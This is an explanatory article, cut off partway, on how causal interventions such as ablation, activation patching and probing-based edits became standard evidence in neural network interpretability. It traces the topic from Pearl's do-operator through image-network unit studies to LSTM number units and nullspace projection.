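# How causal interventions became the standard of evidence in neural network interpretability

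## What it means to intervene on a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. Training tunes those weights on examples. The trained network may label photographs or continue a text very well, but training does not reveal how it does so. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain this. They can record what happens inside a network and look for patterns, or they can change something inside it and measure the effect on the output. Experiments that change something are called causal interventions. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey the field in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* and date the first signs of the present wave of such experiments to 2017 and 2018. By 2026 one type of intervention, activation patching, had become the standard tool for causal work on language models, according to *Language-Switching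 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function *f* to the sum:

o_j = f( Σ_i w_ji · o_i )

The number o_j is the unit's activation. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with every input. Units are arranged in layers, and researchers also call the vector of a whole layer's activations an activation.

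Most current language models are transformers, whose parts *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. The MLP layer consists of ordinary units and processes each position separately. At the end, the model converts its last vector into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

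Heads and MLP layers communicate through the residual stream. Each of them takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so that at any depth the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

This makes interventions easy to carry out, since a researcher can replace one head's contribution by swapping one term. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because every later layer takes its input from the altered sum. The change in the final output therefore combines the head's own contribution with the responses of later components. Elhage and colleagues add that rotating the stream, together with the matrices that use it, would not change the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and a meaningful quantity may lie along a direction that mixes many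 of them.

### Observing an activation and setting it

A unit may be active whenever a picture contains a dog, or a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) may be able to predict from one layer whether a sentence is in the past tense. Both findings show that activations correlate with a property, but neither shows whether the network uses those activations to produce its output.

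The standard notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) contrasts two expressions. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y if someone set X to x in every case. For example, a patient with a symptom is more likely to have the disease that causes it, but artificially producing or suppressing the symptom does not change the probability of the disease.

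Pearl also defines the do operator mechanically. A causal model is a list of equations, one per variable, such as x = f_X(z, u_X) and y = f_Y(x, u_Y), where the u terms stand for background factors. The operation do(X = x₀) replaces the equation for x with x = x₀ and leaves every other equation unchanged. X then no longer depends on z or u_X, but it still affects Y. A researcher can do this literally in a neural network by stopping the program at one activation, overwriting its value and letting the rest of the computation run.

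In medicine or economics, it is hard to estimate the effect of do(x) when nobody can run the experiment, and Pearl stresses that estimating it from observational data always requires causal assumptions that the data cannot test. Researchers can run the experiment on a neural network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that a network's variables can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision, unlike those of brains, economies or the weather. They add that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network because we have its weights. We still need a simpler description that a person can follow and that remains true to those facts.

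Associations inside a network mislead because all its activations depend on the same input, so many of them rise and fall together whether or not they affect each other. Mozer and Smolensky gave an early demonstration in *Skeletonization* (1988). They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They trained a small network with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task, but the trained weights followed the correlations (3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and about zero for D). Anyone who inspected the weights would have concluded that the network relied on B and C as well. Removing inputs showed that it relied almost entirely on A, whose relevance was 5.36. The relevance of C was 0.06, and B and D were negligible too.

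*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that current work makes a causal claim when it states that an attention head mediates a behaviour or that a group of components computes a function. Accurate prediction from the activations does not establish such a claim.

### Which value to put in

The expression do(Z = z) requires a value z, and much of the technical argument about interventions is about which value to choose. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes the information that a component carries. The appendix of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) states the basic requirement that the new value must not depend on the input, which any constant satisfies.

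Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. It is the simplest option, but, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a head's output along some direction always lies between 5 and 6, zero is far outside the range that later layers received in training, and the damage may come more from this unusual value than from the loss of information. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over some set of inputs. In the 2018 experiments, which used image networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation. One plausible reason is that many units in such networks output zero on most inputs, so zero is a more typical value for them than the mean.

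Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it took on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that resample ablation and mean ablation both delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. If all the inputs are English sentences about landmarks, the replacement still carries the information that the text is English. This lets a researcher isolate a narrow task, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

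Mean ablation and resample ablation can also give very different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of different replacements. Suppose a unit takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, and the output is its square, which is always 1. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, so the output drops to 0 and the unit appears to have a large effect. Resample ablation sets the unit to −1 or +1, so the output stays at 1 and the unit appears irrelevant. *The Hydra Effect* rates resampling as probably the most principled choice because every replacement is a value that the network really produces. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, warns that a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of another.

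### Activation patching and its names

Activation patching uses a deliberately chosen prompt as the second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher picks a matched prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the activation at one place, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows where the difference between the prompts affects the output.

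The second prompt determines which components the intervention locates. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that detect the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate those that select which attribute of the landmark to recall. The intervention misses components that do the same thing for both prompts, even if the model depends on them heavily.

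The clean run is the one in which the behaviour occurs, and the corrupted run is a matched run in which it does not. Activations can be copied from either run into the other. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* does both with a model that switches from English to French after a particular sequence of trigger tokens. In the corrupted run, noise replaces the trigger's embeddings and the model continues in English. Copying one component's clean activation into this run shows how much of the French output that component can restore. The reverse patch, from the corrupted run into the clean one, shows how much of the French output is lost when the component's clean activation is replaced.

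Authors do not agree on terminology. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, but some of these also have narrower meanings. Causal tracing first referred to a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues corrupted a run by adding noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject. Other authors use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name. Resample ablation normally means a patch from a corrupted run into a clean one. Interchange intervention is used in work that tests whether an activation plays the role of a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. The narrower meanings are more useful because readers can tell from them which experiment was run.

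### Necessity and sufficiency

The direction of a patch can reverse its result. Take two units, A and B, that both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let the network's output be either their maximum or their minimum. (Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logical OR and AND gates.)

| Run | A | B | Output if maximum | Output if minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
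| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A spoiled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is the maximum of A and B, spoiling either unit alone in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 1. A researcher who only spoiled units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the output depends only on these two. Restoring A in the corrupted run would fully recover the output. If the output is the minimum, spoiling either unit in the clean run is enough to lose the 1, and restoring only one of them in the corrupted run does not bring it back.

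Corrupting a component in the clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour needs that component's clean activation when everything else is intact. Restoring a component in the corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether its clean activation is enough to bring the behaviour back when everything else is corrupted. Under the maximum, each unit is sufficient but neither is necessary, while under the minimum, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Transformers contain both structures. Some heads take over when another head fails, as under the maximum, and some can only work on the output of an earlier head, as under the minimum.

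Spoiling A and B together would expose the redundancy. But a layer of *n* units has 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to test in a large model.

Restoring one component can also be sufficient to bring back a model's answer even if that component doesn't compute the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring only the later unit brings back the answer, while restoring only the head does not. The unit still depends on the head, because its clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

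### Lesions, pruning and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists faced these difficulties first. In a lesion study, they infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after that region is damaged. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) presents ablation as a technique common to neuroscience and the study of artificial networks, and notes that silencing one neuron at a time is technically hard in a living brain. This is easy in an artificial network, where the experimenter can also record how every other unit responds.

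Within computing, ablation grew partly out of pruning, the removal of unneeded units to make a network smaller. Mozer and Smolensky, who wanted both to prune networks and to understand them, defined a unit's relevance by comparing the network's error with and without it. One of their networks learned a rule with one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other handled the exception. Their average relevance over 100 repetitions was 1.49 and 0.17, respectively. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that a single simple rule describes, but it would get one input wrong. Because testing the removal of each unit required a full pass through the training data, Mozer and Smolensky estimated the effect from a derivative instead. Mueller and colleagues treat this work as pruning and date the interest in interventions much later,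 but relevance, as defined here, measures the effect of an ablation.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the best-known warning about lesions. It applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502, which has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I. The chip's "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the system still reached the first frame of each game. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200 and stopped exactly one for 186.

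If those 186 results are read like a lesion study, they suggest that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happened to need before its first frame and another did not. Observing the transistors was also misleading, because some switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those Jonas and Kording displayed had any direct role in setting it.

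The lesion results were correct, in that each of the 186 transistors was necessary for one game under the conditions of the test. The error is in inferring that a transistor is for a particular game because the game fails without it, and more lesions of the same kind would not have corrected this. Jonas and Kording thought lesions would be far more informative if the experimenter could also control exactly which code the processor was executing, to isolate one computation at a time. The matched prompts used in activation patching give researchers some of that control over a language model, though only through its input.

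## Removing single units from image networks, 2018 to 2020

By 2018, researchers had found many units in image networks that respond to something a person can name, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. They had found most of them by observation, running many pictures through a network and looking at the ones that activated a unit most strongly. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Ari Morcos and three colleagues at DeepMind, used ablation to test whether networks depend on such units and concluded that they may not. Researchers at MIT and Harvard replied the same year that overall accuracy, the usual measure of damage, hides large losses in particular classes of picture.

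### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. One was a small MLP that recognises the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The other two were convolutional networks, one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and one with 50 layers for ImageNet, a much larger dataset. A convolutional network applies each of its small filters at every position in a picture, so each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Morcos and colleagues treated a whole feature map as one unit and ablated it by setting the grid to zero.

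They first measured how much a network relies on individual units in general. They removed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at the accuracy of random guessing. The earlier it falls, the more the network relies on individual units.

Morcos and colleagues shuffled a share of the training labels for some networks, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". A network can only memorise such labels, because no rule connects them to the pictures. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although the size of the effect did not always follow the share of shuffled labels exactly. The researchers reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to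 carry information the network depends on.

The pattern also appeared in 200 networks of identical design trained on CIFAR-10 without false labels. These networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the pictures and the learning rate. The five that generalised best to new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures.

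If good networks rely little on any single unit, it is unclear what their highly selective units contribute. To test this, Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

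They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's error on new pictures. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

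Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may be unnecessary for good performance or even harmful to it, and that explanations built on such units may be misleading. They also found that networks trained with batch normalization, a common method that rescales activations, had less selective units and withstood ablation better. They measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, and noted that the result might not extend to units that detect features. Their index also gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the tests with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and obtained similar results.

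### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so a severe loss in one class can leave it almost unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy on each class separately after removing a unit. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

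One unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy over all scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

These figures are consistent because every class had the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms together lower it by about 0.1 points, roughly half of the total loss. Morcos and colleagues would correctly have found that the unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but anyone who looked only at that number would miss one of the network's most important units for recognising youth hostels.

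Removing other units had similar effects to removing the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Some classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, which further reduced the average drop in accuracy, but these classes had no evident connection to what the unit detected.

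Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit lowers overall accuracy less, but they also found that it lowers accuracy more on the worst-hit class. Given a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple classifier identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes.

A statistical objection to looking at the worst-hit class is that, with 365 classes and 200 test pictures in each, some class will probably show a noticeable drop by chance. A control with random rotations addresses much of this objection. A layer's activations form a vector with one coordinate per unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated this vector at random, set one coordinate of the rotated vector to zero and rotated it back, which removes a direction that mixes many units. The rotation itself has no effect because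 the reverse rotation undoes it.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. Chance alone cannot explain the difference, because the researchers chose the worst-hit class the same way each time. Removing a unit also lowered overall accuracy more, but only by a tiny amount. Individual units thus have a special role in these networks, unlike the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream.

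How much a class depends on one unit also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to any one class, and fewer units there matched a recognisable concept. Removing single units from the layer before it did more damage than in the original network. The retrained network was only two points less accurate, so a network can recognise the same scenes almost as well with its information much more spread out.

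The effect of removing a unit also depends on the size of the network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a digit-classification network with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points from 94.6%, mostly through losses on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing a different unit lowered it by 11.6 points, almost entirely through losses on the digit 1. Removing two units together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that some units carried overlapping information.

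### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the test from single units to groups. They concentrated on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places. For each type of scene, they used training pictures to rank the units by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They then measured, on separate pictures, the effect of removing groups of units, so that a unit ranked high by luck would not inflate the result.

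The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network had received no labels for these objects. The table shows its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (50% by guessing) and at naming the right scene out of 365 (0.27% by guessing).

| Units removed from the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
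| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most important for that class, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. When they kept only those 20 units in the layer, the network still recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before but could do almost nothing else. They repeated the experiment for every scene class. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the layer's other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

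As a group, the 20 units were therefore necessary and almost sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. They were almost sufficient only compared with other units in their layer, because all earlier layers remained intact.

The units that best matched a recognisable object or material tended to be important for many classes, while units that mattered for one class or none were harder to interpret. This helps explain why class selectivity is an imperfect guide to a unit's meaning. A snow detector can be useful for every snowy scene, so it could have a modest class selectivity index even though it responds only to snow. Morcos and colleagues had left this possibility open when they distinguished features from classes.

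### Switching trees and doors off and on

When researchers ablate part of a network that generates pictures, they can see what disappears, whereas in a classifier they can observe the effect only through the scores for a fixed list of classes. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. They used a separate model to mark where each type of object appeared, and found units whose activations overlapped with one type, such as the trees in generated pictures of churches. Because this overlap was only a correlation, they then forced the units off and on.

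They measured the result as an average causal effect. For a set of units U and a type of object c, it is:

δ(U → c) = E[ s_c(x_on) ] − E[ s_c(x_off) ]

The picture x_on is what the network produces when the units in U are fixed at a high value, their typical activation where the object is present. The picture x_off is what it produces when they are set to zero. The function s_c is 1 wherever the object appears and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many pictures and locations. If trees covered 30% of locations with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.25. The published version also divides by how common the object is, so that rare and common objects can be compared. In Pearl's terms, the effect compares two settings of the do operator.

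Most objects depended on several units, and the layer had too many possible sets of units to test them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly they intervened on it. They adjusted all the numbers together to increase the average causal effect while keeping the numbers small, then selected the 20 units with the highest numbers.

In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 such units removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely vanished. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Another possible reason is redundancy, since many units can represent the same object. In a GAN for living rooms, for example, 65 units in one layer matched sofas. In the 2020 paper,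 removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees in church pictures by 53.3%. The network filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

Switching on 20 door units made the network add doors to buildings in the church images, especially where there was already a window, but not to trees or the sky. Each door's size, style and orientation suited the wall. To find out why location mattered, Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers. The change grew until the twelfth layer, but its effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore suppress a door where it doesn't fit its surroundings, though Bau and colleagues could not explain how. An average causal effect doesn't show this dependence on location, much as overall accuracy doesn't show damage to one class.

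Some of the GAN's units made its pictures worse. People who looked through the units found 20 that were most active where pictures had visible flaws. Setting these 20 to zero lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. This supports the idea that a network can perform better without some of its units, but the researchers chose these units because they were active near flaws, not because they were selective.

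### Training networks for or against selectivity

An ablation shows how a finished network performs without a unit that was present throughout its training. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore intervened on training itself. They added the mean class selectivity of the network's units to the quantity that training minimises:

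loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos left out the final layer because each of its units must respond to one class for the network to give an answer.

In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy not significantly different from the original, but further reductions hurt accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by roughly two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at a high setting the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

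In principle, a network trained with the penalty could move its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations in each layer and found that their selectivity also fell as the penalty increased. The penalty therefore seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network rather than moved it to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity available from combinations hardly changed.

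Morcos and colleagues had measured how much a unit contributes to accuracy over all classes, and Zhou and colleagues had measured which classes depend on it. Leavitt and Morcos instead tested whether a network performs better when its units are more selective. Removing the bed unit from an ordinary AlexNet can damage its recognition of youth hostels even if another network can learn to recognise them without such a unit.

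### Later work on the dispute

Both authors later contributed to a study that limits their conclusion. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), then declined in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from these layers did more damage early in training than later. The network was less accurate when the researchers penalised selectivity from the start, but about as accurate as usual when they began the penalty after one to five epochs. The researchers regard the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers as leftovers from an early stage of training in which they were useful. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of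 layers did more damage than removing random ones.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) return to the dispute in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, but study individual weights rather than whole units. They compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal changed accuracy most. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, where unrelated rankings would give 10%. Removing the largest 10% and retraining the rest left accuracy 10–20% below its original level, but almost all of the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance outside that band.

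The two 2018 results have recent counterparts outside image recognition. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 units specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model. This affected the model's classification of particular genres, while switching off random units had no effect. But in a model of gene activity, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that removing 20 random attention heads did more damage than removing the heads that best matched known relationships between genes. Whether interpretable components matter more than others has to be tested in each model.

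An ablation that does no damage is also weak evidence that a component is unimportant. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), disabling the attention patterns of trained models lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average on data like the training data but had substantial effects on different kinds of data, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Redundancy can hide a component's role even on familiar data. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single readable unit from a language model barely changed its predictions, whereas removing the same feature's direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

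## From decoding information to removing it in language models

Researchers who studied language models in the late 2010s also relied largely on observation, mostly through probes. To train one of these small classifiers, a researcher runs the model on sentences whose words carry labels, such as their parts of speech, and saves the activation vector *h* for each word. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one score per label from *h* and chooses the highest:

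scores = A·h + b

Training the probe adjusts A and b but leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the labels, whether or not the model uses it. But some of the accuracy may come from what the probe learned during its own training.

### What the probe itself learns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution. They gave every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. They reasoned that a probe could learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

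On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on random ones. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on random tags to 80.6% but barely changed its score on real tags. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

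Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than rival probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels instead of accuracy, which penalises a probe that has to memorise a lot.

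### Information the model does not need

Better probes still cannot show that a model uses the information they detect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task for which a linguistic property was useless. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and every sentence in one training set was in the past tense, so tense could not help them decide.

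Probes could still predict tense from these networks' activations about as well as from those of networks trained on the same amount of mixed text. For a network that adds up its word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.2% and 82.4% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% but remained similar for both kinds of network.

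They also built an artificial task in which only the first letters of two strings mattered, and inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information simply because nothing forces it to discard it. None of these networks was a transformer, but one counterexample is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode. A model can also fail to use information it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, a 2018 study of Basque, found that probes could largely recover the information needed to predict a word's ending even when the network predicted the wrong one.

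### Correcting a network's memory

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a probe to intervene on a network as well as to decode information from it. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in a hidden activation and a memory cell. They studied subject-verb agreement. After "the boys near the car", the network should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular.

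Probes trained to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural did much better on sentences that the network got right. In the upper layer's memory cell, their average accuracy was 91% for these sentences and 65% for those it got wrong. The difference was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the network just after the subject, calculated the probe's error L relative to the correct answer and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced it:

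h_new = h − 0.5 · ∂L/∂h

They made the same change to the memory cell and let the network read the rest of the sentence. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network slightly preferred "suggest" before the change and preferred "suggests" after it. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

The natural set contained only 41 sentences, so the first increase amounts to three more correct answers. The 369 nonsense sentences provide firmer evidence, with 18 more correct answers. The method cannot repair the network's errors in general, because the experimenter has to supply the right answer, but it shows that the directions the probe found affect the network's choice of verb several words later.

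### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the individual units responsible by setting each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, as in "the boys near the car", removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, which is about chance. When a singular subject was followed by a plural noun, removing unit 988 cut it from 87.2% to 54.2%. No other unit had a comparable effect.

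Each unit mattered for only one type of subject. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. As with the bed unit in AlexNet, averaging over varied inputs can hide a unit's role, which the constructed sentences revealed.

Lakretz and colleagues also examined how these units hold a number in memory. At each word, an LSTM unit updates its memory C as follows:

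C_new = f · C_old + i · C_candidate

The forget gate *f* controls how much of the old value remains, and the input gate *i* controls how much new information enters. To keep the subject's number while the model reads another noun, a unit needs *f* near 1 and *i* near 0. Another unit, 1150, was active from the subject to the verb, and its weights pushed the gates of both number units toward these values. The evidence for its role comes mainly from its activity and weights. Removing it alone did not have the kind of effect that removing the number units had. Removing it together with other units that tracked sentence structure did reduce accuracy on several kinds of difficult sentence.

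The model still performed well on easy sentences after either number unit was removed, because other units also stored the number of the most recent noun. Removing ten of these short-range units harmed performance on easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten units.

In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found a similar mechanism in an Italian model, for both number and grammatical gender. They reasoned that with so few units carrying number over long distances, the network should fail when it has to remember two subjects at once, as in "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". The network handled the outer pair, "boys" and "know", but its accuracy on the inner pair, "father" and "watches", fell below chance. Human readers also made more errors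 on the inner pair, but stayed above chance.

### Removing a property from the whole vector

Removing one unit at a time works well when a few units carry the property, but can miss information spread over many. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed a property from a model's whole activation vector and measured how this changed its predictions. They used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender and other sensitive attributes. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

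1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. Its weights form a vector *w*, and its score depends only on the part of *h* that lies along *w*.
2. Subtract that part: h_new = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w. Now w·h_new = 0 for every word, so the classifier has nothing left to use. The set of vectors for which its score is zero is its nullspace.
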